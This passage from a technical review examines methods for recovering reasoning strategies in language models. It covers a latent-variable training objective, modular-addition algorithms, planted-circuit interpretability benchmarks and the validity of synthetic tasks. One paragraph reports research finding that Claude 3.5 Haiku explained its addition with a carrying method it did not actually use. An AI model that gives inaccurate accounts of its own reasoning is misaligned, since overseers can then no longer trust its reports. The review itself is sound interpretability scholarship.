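Surprisal weighting hardly raises the branching token's weight and mostly lowers the weights of the other tokens. Even with equal weights, the branching token accounts for 85% of the loss that z could remove. The two schemes differ more in how much the loss rises when predictions of the other tokens get slightly worse. If the generator gets 0.1 bits worse at each of the three predictable tokens while it learns to use z, equal weights add 0.075 bits to the loss and surprisal weights add 0.005. This tolerance may be why surprisal weighting helps training leave the starting point, though Altabaa and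 Lafferty do not test that explanation separately.

Too much tolerance can be harmful. Altabaa and Lafferty suspect that in runs that used only surprisal weights, the generator got worse at ordinary tokens because the loss gave them so little weight. They therefore recommend setting α above 0.

Surprisal weights can also make the generator's mixture of strategies differ from the base model's. In list summation, suppose right-to-left addition differs from the other two strategies at the first token, and those two differ from each other only later. A right-to-left trace then has one branching token of 1.58 bits, while each of the others has two, of 0.58 and 1 bits. At the first token, the right-to-left choice gets a weight of 1 (relative to equal weighting) and the alternative gets 0.69. A generator that ignored z would minimise this loss by adding from right to left 42% of the time, instead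 of the base model's one third.

Doing so lowers the loss by only about 1%, and this gain disappears if z fully determines the strategy, because the router then sets the shares. But if z is only partly informative, the adapted model may drift, and Distributional Fidelity would not detect the drift.

### What the loss rewards

To analyse which codes training should favour, Altabaa and Lafferty go back to the standard loss, without token weights, and add a penalty for complexity. They also assume that z has a fixed number of values. The loss then splits exactly into five parts:

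loss = H(Y | X) − (1 − β) · I(Y; Z | X) + generator gap + β · router gap + λ · C

H(Y | X) is the base model's uncertainty about the trace, which training cannot change. I(Y; Z | X) is the information the encoder's z carries about the trace.

The generator gap is the KL divergence from the distribution of traces that occur with each z to the distribution the generator produces for that z. The router gap is the KL divergence from the encoder's overall distribution over z on a problem to the router's distribution. C is a theoretical stand-in for the tendency of networks and their training to favor simple solutions, and λ sets its strength.

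Information in z lowers the reconstruction error by I(Y; Z | X) and raises the penalty by the same amount before the loss multiplies it by β. The net change in the loss is −(1 − β) · I(Y; Z | X). At β = 1 the two effects cancel, which is why the useless and perfect codes tied earlier. When β is above 1, the loss penalises information in z, and when β is below 1, it rewards information of any kind.

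The formula also explains the rows in which only one network had changed. When the encoder identifies the strategy but the generator does not use it, z carries 1 bit and the generator gap is also 1 bit, so the loss at β = 0.1 is 1 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.1.

Altabaa and Lafferty prove that the KL divergence from the base model's distribution to the adapted model's is at most the sum of the two gaps, so a small sum guarantees that the adapted model preserves the mixture. A strong complexity penalty can undermine this guarantee by favoring a simpler but less accurate model. Reducing λ towards 0 closes the gaps if the model class contains an exact solution. But it also removes the preference for simple codes, so the loss increasingly selects the code that carries the most information.

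### The recovery theorem

For each encoder q, let A(q) be the smallest combined cost of the two gaps and complexity that any available router and generator can achieve. For β below 1, minimising the loss is then the same as maximising

score(q) = I(Y; Z | X) − A(q) / (1 − β)

Let q* be the encoder that sets z to each trace's reference strategy. The *margin* at distance δ is the score of q* minus the highest score of any encoder at least δ away from q*, where distance is measured by either the weak or the strong recovery distance. By the theorem, if this margin is positive, every encoder that minimises the loss is less than δ from q*.

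The theorem holds because a minimiser of the loss must score at least as high as q*, while a positive margin means that every encoder at distance δ or more scores lower than q*. The proof is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the margin is positive. The theorem doesn't establish this for any real network or task, and Altabaa and Lafferty do not measure the margin in their experiments.

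They do give a condition that is easier to interpret. If wrong encoders carry at most γ_I more information than q* and need a router and generator that are at least γ_A more complex, the margin is positive whenever γ_A > (1 − β) · γ_I. The reference strategies can therefore beat alternatives that carry more information, if the router and generator built around them are sufficiently simpler.

#### When a nuisance feature wins

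The random separators proposed earlier show how the margin can be negative. With three equally likely strategies and four equally likely separators, each problem has 12 traces, and the uncertainty about the trace is 3.58 bits. Let z have four values, enough for either feature. With no complexity cost, and a router and generator flexible enough to close both gaps, the losses at β = 0.1 are:

| What z encodes | Information | Loss |
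|---|---|---|
| strategy | 1.58 bits | 3.58 − 0.9 × 1.58 = 2.16 |
| separator | 2 bits | 3.58 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.78 |

Encoding the separator in z gives a loss about 0.37 bits lower than encoding the strategy. Training has worked as intended and found the minimum, but z carries no information about the strategy. To reverse the result, the separator code would have to be at least 0.37 bits more complex than the strategy code. It is more likely to be less complex, because switching punctuation marks requires a smaller change to the generator than switching procedures.

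Surprisal weights would not help in this case. The separator has 2 bits of surprisal the first time it appears, so it would get more weight than a strategy choice, which has 1.58 bits. If each feature is uncertain at one token, the separator's share of the loss rises from 56% with equal weights to 61% with surprisal weights. A z of 64 numbers can encode both features, so the separator need not displace the strategy in practice.

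#### When z changes meaning

A code whose meaning changes from problem to problem leads to a different failure. It carries exactly as much information as a code with a fixed meaning, so only A(q) can distinguish them. If the two codes also have equal cost, the strong margin cannot be positive at any distance up to the changing code's distance.

The penalty in the loss doesn't prevent z from changing meaning between lists, because the router receives the problem as input and can use z differently for each one. Any tendency toward a single meaning has to come from the network and its training. Such a tendency is plausible, since a generator with a fixed meaning for z doesn't have to compute which meaning applies to each list.

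#### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorem describes an exact minimum over the full distribution of traces. Altabaa and Lafferty extend it to finite samples. The number of traces their bound requires grows with 1/margin², so halving the margin quadruples that number.

The bound is too loose to guide an experiment. One version assumes that the sets of encoders, routers and generators are finite, and that every generator gives every possible trace at least some minimum probability. If traces are 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has only 100 tokens, there are 100²⁰ possible traces, so this minimum is at most 1 in 100²⁰. For β = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 nats, a million candidates of each kind and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of more than 100 million traces. That many would be sufficient, but a real experiment may succeed with far fewer.

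More importantly, the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, but as described earlier, training may never leave its starting point. The theorem also leaves out the surprisal weights, so it does not explain why they should work better than the standard loss. Altabaa and Lafferty call their theory preliminary and acknowledge that its connection to actual training remains open.

### What the experiments found

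The main experiments used the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For each, Altabaa and Lafferty trained one router and generator on all six task families together, with a z of 64 numbers. A separate grid of 504 runs used randomly initialised models to compare settings in more detail. The main comparison covered five types of objective:

| Objective | Reconstruction term |
|---|---|
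| standard ELBO | ordinary reconstruction error |
| global scale | error divided by the base model's loss, with equal weights |
| token weighting | error divided by the base model's loss, with surprisal weights |
| global and token | a mixture of the previous two terms |
| token inverse | error divided by the base model's loss, with inverse-surprisal weights |

Altabaa and Lafferty present their results in charts and give no numerical scores in the text or tables, so their findings are best read as a comparison between objectives, not as exact success rates.

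The probes described in the opening section had already decoded the strategy from the base models' activations across much of the benchmark. The standard objective therefore failed because training did not move this information into z, not because the base models lacked it.

#### Fidelity without alignment

Models adapted with the standard objective kept producing valid traces, but z either had no effect or did not correspond to the strategies. High fidelity is easy to achieve because the adapted model starts close to the base model. The training curves show that a model's fidelity can rise without a matching rise in Analogical Consistency, the paper's measure of whether the same z leads to the same strategy on different problems.

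The new objective and its variants kept the traces valid and aligned z with the strategies. In the randomly initialised grid, Altabaa and Lafferty scored each objective at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 by multiplying fidelity by consistency. The standard objective scored low at all three values, while the new ones scored well once β was small enough. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the penalty for a strategy code outweighed its benefit at β = 1, even after dividing by the base model's loss.

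The contrast is the strongest result in the paper. It appears whether models started from pretrained or random weights, and the grid makes it unlikely that a poor choice of β explains it. The sizes of the differences are less certain, because Altabaa and Lafferty report the best run for each class of method.

More surprisingly, z kept its meaning from problem to problem. A code that separated the strategies differently on each list would have reduced the reconstruction error just as well, so the high consistency suggests that the networks are biased toward a shared code, at least within a task family. According to the theory, this bias arises because a shared code is less complex, but no experiment measured the complexity of the competing codes.

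#### The inverse-surprisal control

Reversing the weights weakened the alignment between z and the strategies, which suggests that an arbitrary uneven weighting would not have worked, or at least not as well. This comparison is better evidence about the cause than one with the standard objective, because the original and reversed versions both divide by the base model's loss and differ only in which tokens they emphasise.

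The control also changes how much the model gains from using z. In the four-token example, a z that determines the branching token removes up to 99% of the loss with surprisal weights but only 25% with inverse weights, while the penalty for that z stays the same. Inverse weights may therefore have failed partly because they reduced the benefit of an informative z relative to its penalty, much as a larger β would. A stricter control would adjust β so that a perfect strategy code had the same benefit relative to its penalty in both versions.

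Surprisal weights emphasise whatever the base model cannot predict, which in this benchmark is almost entirely the strategy or its opening tag. The control therefore also does not show that the weights pick out strategies as such.

#### Weighted loss and alignment

Runs with lower surprisal-weighted reconstruction error tended to have higher Analogical Consistency. Altabaa and Lafferty interpret this as evidence for how their method works, but the link is correlational, and the methods differ in other ways that could affect both quantities.

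Part of the correlation is almost inevitable. The traces for a given problem differ almost only in their strategy, so if the generator can predict the branching tokens from z with very little error, z must identify the strategy on that problem. A low weighted error therefore nearly guarantees weak recovery. It does not guarantee that z means the same thing on other problems, so we learn something new only from the correlation between weighted error and consistency across problems.

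The equally weighted error was less closely related to consistency, especially in runs trained only with surprisal weights. In those runs, errors on ordinary tokens could raise the total even when z controlled the strategy well.

An experiment could test the causal claim more directly by holding the objective fixed and giving the encoder varying, limited amounts of information about the branching tokens. If consistency rose and fell with the amount, the explanation would be stronger. Another version could reveal only the separator in a benchmark with random separators, which would lower the weighted error without improving strategy recovery.

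#### One region of z, several meanings

Altabaa and Lafferty plotted the encoder's average z for traces at several stages of training. The points started as one overlapping cloud and gradually separated by task family and strategy. Such plots compress 64 numbers into a few dimensions, so traces that overlap in a plot may still be separate in z. The plots alone also don't show that the generator uses the separation, but the consistency scores provide evidence that it does.

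The same region of z could correspond to different strategies in different families, so a value that led to pairwise addition on a list might also lead to bubble sort on an unsorted list. When Altabaa and Lafferty pooled all the families, a linear probe could not tell the strategies apart from z alone, but it could when they also gave it the task's identity.

Reusing regions may be efficient, since the generator can already identify the family from the problem. But it means z can't be read as one general dictionary of strategies. Analogical Consistency does not test for such a dictionary, because it compares two problems from the same family, and no sorting algorithm obviously corresponds to pairwise addition.

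#### Limits of the comparison

Both pretrained models are small, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and both were trained on the benchmark's rigid traces before Altabaa and Lafferty tried to separate the strategies. The method worked at these sizes, but the same low-rank correction might be easier or harder to train in a much larger model.

The baselines also omit two known remedies for latent collapse. The grid included runs that raised β gradually, a common remedy, but none of the five types of objective involved raising β from a low value several times during training or giving the encoder extra updates before each change to the generator. Altabaa and Lafferty cite work on both. The extra encoder updates are directly relevant, since the starting point is difficult precisely because the two networks have to change together. The results show that the new objective beats the standard one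 on this benchmark, but not that it beats the best existing remedy.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A replication would need little data collection because the program generates every problem and reference trace. The models are also small enough to test with multiple seeds and a wider range of β.

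## Strategies hidden in a network's computation

When a network outputs only an answer, researchers have to infer its strategy from its weights, its activations or the pattern of its confidence. Much of this research uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. Networks that made no mistakes on new sums still appeared to use different algorithms, and the paper describes two of them in detail.

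### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms first place every number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With 12 numbers, adjacent numbers are 30° apart, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°.

The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles. The total of 390° is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. Because the network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, it needs the identity

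cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and a similar one for the sine. Both multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

The *Pizza* algorithm needs no such multiplication. It averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint from the centre. Here are two sums that both equal 1:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
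|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 | 390°, or 30° |

The midpoints are on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. Every pair that sums to 1 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. To find the right line, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with 0).

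Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards 0 as the two inputs approach opposite positions.

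Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one Pizza network, consecutive numbers were 17 places apart on the first circle, 3 on the second and 44 on the third. For two inputs that differ by 26, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the network can get the answer from the second and third circles.

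### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two example networks, one for each algorithm, with two measures:

| Measure | Pizza example | Clock example |
|---|---|---|
| gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how an output score responds to small changes in each input's position. Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, so the same small change to either input has the same effect. Clock multiplies coordinates, so the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Similarly, (x + y)² has slope 2(x + y) in both x and y, while xy has slope y in x and slope x in y.

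*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference almost determines the score, as expected from the extra Pizza factor.

They also kept one circle at a time and discarded the rest of the input representation. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With a single circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

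### What determines the algorithm

The two example networks differed in their *attention*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. (Most language models are transformers.) The Clock network computed its attention weights from the input, and the Pizza network used constant weights. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of the two:

attention used = α · computed attention + (1 − α) · constant attention

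As α rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher α. The proposed explanation is that extra width strengthens the linear layers, which favour Pizza, more than it strengthens attention, which supplies the multiplication for Clock. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

Initial weights also affect which circles a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simpler network. Each circle corresponds to a *frequency*, the number of times its wave repeats as the input runs through all the numbers. Several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between input and output weights. Two networks with different seeds can therefore carry out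 the same algorithm on different circles.

Many networks in the 2023 experiments fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had input positions that met the paper's standard for a circle. The share was between 6 and 12% among those with two to four layers. The standard was strict, so some of the others may have had slightly imperfect circles. But some networks in the paper arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and a test whose only reference labels were Clock and Pizza would have no correct label for them.

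### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem identifies a whole number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each number in this range has a unique pair of remainders because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

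A neuron can respond to a remainder if its weights follow a wave. With modulus 66, a wave that repeats every 6 numbers gives the same response to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With modulus 59, no such wave fits exactly because 59 is prime. The neuron instead responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle, which the paper calls an *approximate coset*.

Each frequency supports several possible answers, and the network combines frequencies until one answer stands out. On the three circles with steps 17, 3 and 44, the correct answer scores 1 on each under the Clock formula, for a total of 3. An answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99, −0.62 and 0.19, for a total of 0.56. The two answers score almost the same on the first circle, but the wrong one scores much lower on the second.

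McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the correct answer clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, a network that picks frequencies at random needs 4 of them for modulus 59 and 8 for modulus 5,900 to have at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by 10% of the maximum score.

Experiments on networks of one to four layers, with many moduli, support the theory. The number of learned frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy under a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave. The simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no learned input positions, are an exception. They use about half as many frequencies as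 there are numbers, far more than the logarithmic rule requires.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. Suppose a first-layer neuron adds one wave for each input, with the same shift φ in both. If θₐ and θ_b are the inputs' angles, then

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ · (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

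The brackets contain the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza midpoint, so such a neuron receives only what Pizza uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this structure in a group of neurons in the Clock network that the 2023 study had published, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with computed attention and those with constant attention had almost the same distribution of shifts.

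This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but the two example networks differ in distance irrelevance, at 0.17 and 0.85. Networks can share a first-layer representation but compute scores from it in different ways. The finer label also helps predict errors, since only the Pizza example failed at particular differences when it was reduced to one circle.

Researchers have not settled on one view. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still cites Clock and Pizza as distinct solutions that can serve as ground truth. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) lists them as two typical algorithms with mixtures in between, and reports the unifying account as a claim. Solutions also differ at a finer level than Clock versus Pizza. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights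 of one kind of network follow nearly square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly.

Whether two accurate networks use "the same strategy" therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Do two accurate networks match? |
|---|---|
| answers | yes |
| approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | yes, if the unifying account is right |
| Clock or Pizza | disputed |
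| set of frequencies | often not, even with the same architecture |

A method that puts all these networks in one group could score perfectly at the second level but no better than chance at the third. An evaluator has to choose the level before scoring, and should be able to say what a finer label would help predict.

### Planting a known mechanism

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows in advance what a trained network computes. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network whose mechanism is known, just as a synthetic benchmark generates traces from known strategies.

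*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input x, a, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. In the compiled network, one component marks each x with a 1, and an attention component averages the marks up to the current position. Each variable in the program has its own place in the activations, so an evaluator knows where a correct method should find it.

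A compiled network was never trained, so its weights may be unusually tidy. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to contain a known *circuit*, a set of components and connections that carries out a task. Their training method uses *interchange interventions*, which run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input.

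Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers by carrying digits. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the program sets its carry variable to 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but insert the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. A network that contains this program should also output 32 when the evaluator replaces the activations assigned to the carry with those from 30 + 47. InterpBench trains networks to match such predictions, and to keep components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

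### How well methods find known mechanisms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods that combines a planted network with four ordinary language models. One track is for finding circuits and the other for finding single variables.

In the ordinary models, the true circuit is unknown, so the first track relies on *faithfulness*. The evaluator keeps the circuit, replaces the activations in the rest of the network with those from a contrasting input, and measures how far the model still prefers the original answer:

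faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit −5 and the proposed circuit 4.2, faithfulness is 9.2/10, or 0.92. In the planted network, the evaluator can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings should average about 0.5.

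The two tests can disagree sharply. One method replaces the activity on each connection in turn and measures the effect. For a task in GPT-2, an early language model, this method found the best circuits by a measure based on faithfulness. For the same task in the planted network, its ranking scored 0.28, while random rankings scored 0.44. The best method, which estimates the effects of connections from gradients, scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first method may have scored poorly because it used fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. The planted network contains only one circuit, so it tests whether a method can locate a mechanism but not whether it can separate two.

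The second track gives methods a hypothesised variable and asks them to find it in the activations. The score is the share of interchange interventions that change the model's output as the hypothesis predicts. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

| Method | Position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|
| distributed alignment search | 77% | 54% |
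| selected neurons | 66% | 47% |
| selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 38% |
| all activations at one position | 46% | 35% |

Distributed alignment search learns directions in the activations that make the interventions succeed. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to describe activations with a few active features. These features did no better than the network's own neurons.

The first three methods use the hypothesised variable during training, either to learn directions or to select neurons and features. Even the sparse autoencoder works without labels only in its first stage. The comparison therefore shows how well methods locate a variable that someone has already hypothesised, whereas strategy recovery requires finding the variable without that hypothesis.

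The low scores for the carry could mean either that the methods failed to find the variable or that the models add without one. In the planted network, a low score can only mean that the method failed.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that a model processes every example the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption is false.

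They first mixed two tasks that a model handles differently. One was simple addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. Each circuit contained 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
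|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture matched or outperformed each one on its own task. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

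This happens because the standard method averages each connection's importance over all examples. A connection that matters a lot for half of them still has a higher average than one that hardly matters for any. So a circuit can have high faithfulness and still contain more than one mechanism. Distributional Fidelity has the same limitation for traces.

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the type of content, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a circuit as failing only when its faithfulness dropped by more than the sampling noise.

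| Outcome | Entity binding | Other three tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both circuits transfer | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| only one transfers | 70 | 16 | 86 |
| neither transfers | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred one way, and seven did not transfer. The one-way pairs do not necessarily use separate mechanisms, because one mechanism may contain the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but even their circuits had a median overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that one task.

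### Grouping examples without labels

To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the examples before looking for circuits:

1. For each example, estimate how much every connection contributes to the model's answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution.
3. Compress the resulting list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar lists.
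5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

No step uses the task or variant label of an individual example, so the labels can serve as a test afterwards.

In all three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. On GPT-2, the method divided two tasks with three variants each into seven clusters. Four clusters contained examples of completing sentences with the right name, and these partly matched the task's variants. The other three contained examples of continuing a repeated sequence, with the variants mixed together.

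Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, all the name-completion examples and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits found on these clusters separated the variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in one more, while random groups produced a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

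The within-task test also used some label information. The automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters produced too many, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the known number of variants. This is the same kind of hint as giving z three values because there are three strategies.

Disagreement with the variant labels isn't necessarily an error, because the labels describe prompts, not mechanisms. Two variants may share a mechanism, and one variant may need several. Agreement is ambiguous too, since differently worded prompts could produce different lists of important connections even if the model treated them in much the same way. The transfer tests help with this, but they also depend on how the researchers divided the prompts.

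This difficulty is partly inherent in studying answer-only networks. A fixed network performs the same computation whenever it receives the same input, so its mechanism can differ only when the problem differs too. Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark avoids this by providing several traces for the same problem.

### Whether a written trace reveals the computation

In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, a model that never wrote a valid search trace found slightly more correct routes than one trained on correct traces. A parser could label a valid trace as A\*, but the label would be weak evidence that the model found its route by that search.

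*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares how a model computes an answer with the model's own explanation. The researchers used a simplified substitute for the network to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and tested their findings with interventions. One path estimated the sum, another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

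That explanation came after the answer, whereas the traces in Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark come before it. A model can read the intermediate results it has already written, so after writing 3+7=10, it can use the 10 in the next step instead of working it out again. The trace may therefore be part of the computation, though it doesn't show how the model obtained each result or whether it used the result later.

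An evaluator could test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose a model is adding 3, 7, 2, 8 from left to right, and we replace 3+7=10 with 3+7=11. If the model continues with 11+2=13 and 13+8=21, it is using the written result. If it continues with 10+2=12, or still ends with 20, it is getting at least some of its numbers directly from the problem.

Without such tests, an evaluator can't rule out that two traces labelled "pairwise" come from different mechanisms. Traces with different labels could also come from much the same mechanism, if the network first computes the total and then fills in the layout z selects.

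A defender of trace labels can reply that people often want to control the written procedure itself. A teacher who asks for a pairwise sum needs a correct one on the page, and a checker can verify its steps without knowing how the network produced them. Someone who samples several solutions to compare them also benefits if the written arguments really differ. For these uses, a z that reliably controls the trace is valuable even if nobody understands the mechanism.

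The label is less useful for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere. Adding a list in pairs takes fewer successive rounds than adding it from left to right, so a model that really adds in pairs might accumulate fewer errors on long lists. A model that writes pairwise sums but gets its totals some other way may not have that advantage.

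## Whether results on synthetic tasks carry over to natural reasoning

A latent variable that selects pairwise addition of four digits has few uses of its own. Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark matters mainly as evidence about harder cases, and that evidence depends on three inferences:

1. From the training traces to other problems in the same family. If a value of z produces pairwise addition on some lists, it should also do so on new ones.
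2. From the six families to other algorithmic tasks. If a training objective separates ways of sorting a list, it should also separate ways of searching a graph.
3. From algorithmic tasks to open-ended reasoning. The same objective should then separate, say, algebraic from geometric proofs.

Generalizing within a task family means that one trained model keeps working across the family. Researchers would train a new z for new tasks, so generalizing to those only requires the method to keep working.

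Analogical Consistency tests the inference within a family directly, but some families are small. The ranges in the benchmark allow only 684 equations, 1,020 base conversions and, if every path starts in the corner, 35 grid problems. Training could cover most of these unless the experimenter sets some aside. Longer problems would be a harder test, because a z that pairs up four numbers may not pair up eight. Similarly, one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models produced far fewer valid traces on the longest problems.

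A result also has to carry over from one network to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for this, and lists several properties that two models might or might not share. Trott studied attention components that attend to the preceding token, using four model sizes with nine random seeds each. These components emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied more. Altabaa and Lafferty's result also combines several claims, which might not all carry over. For example, surprisal weights might still help in a much larger model even if the best value of β changed.

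### Construct and external validity

A benchmark has *construct validity* to the degree that its score is evidence for claims about what its designers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition in its review of 445 language model benchmarks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines *external validity* as the extent to which a finding generalises to other settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) limits claims of external validity to tasks and settings that researchers name, so "the method works on reasoning" would be too vague.

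Whether a score measures recovery of a procedure is a separate question from whether it generalises. In base conversion, the score of a z that encodes only the opening tag may generalise to every number from 1 to 255, but it doesn't measure whether the model recovered a procedure. A high score on sums is better evidence that the model did, but it may not generalise to proofs.

Constructed tasks are common, and they don't make a benchmark invalid. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.7% used constructed tasks and 28.5% used only those, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues warn that the writers of a calculator-free exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on the exam don't predict performance on larger numbers. Altabaa and Lafferty likewise choose equations that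 stay in whole numbers, so their results don't cover cases where one strategy produces awkward fractions.

### How natural strategies differ from synthetic ones

| | Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark | Natural mathematics | What breaks in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of strategies | closed, three per family | open | the parser and Distributional Fidelity |
| strategies per solution | one | often several | the single reference label |
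| frequencies | equal | unequal | detection of rare strategies |
| choice of strategy | independent of the problem | suited to the problem | reuse of one z on any two problems |
| base model | trained on the listed strategies | trained on general text | the explanation of a failure |

The open list of strategies is a problem because a parser can only recognise strategies that someone has described. In Yang and colleagues' study of competition mathematics, four models produced 50 valid strategies that were not among the 217 human strategies. Under Distributional Fidelity, a correct solution that used any of these 50 would count as a failure.

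Natural solutions also combine strategies. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 4,895 competition problems, each with a human solution and a model's solution. They described every solution with strategies from a library of 30, and a typical solution needed three to five. There are 173,971 ways to choose three, four or five strategies from 30, so a z with one value per combination would have too many values to work as a menu. Analogical Consistency would also need a new scoring rule. If two solutions use four strategies each and share three, an exact comparison gives a score of 0, while dividing the three shared strategies by the five used in total gives 0.6.

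When a model uses some strategies less often than others, evaluators may not know that a rare one exists. An evaluator needs 299 traces of the same problem to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that the model uses once in a hundred attempts. Yang and colleagues ran the best model three times on their subset of 20 problems and recovered only 39 of the 55 human strategies.

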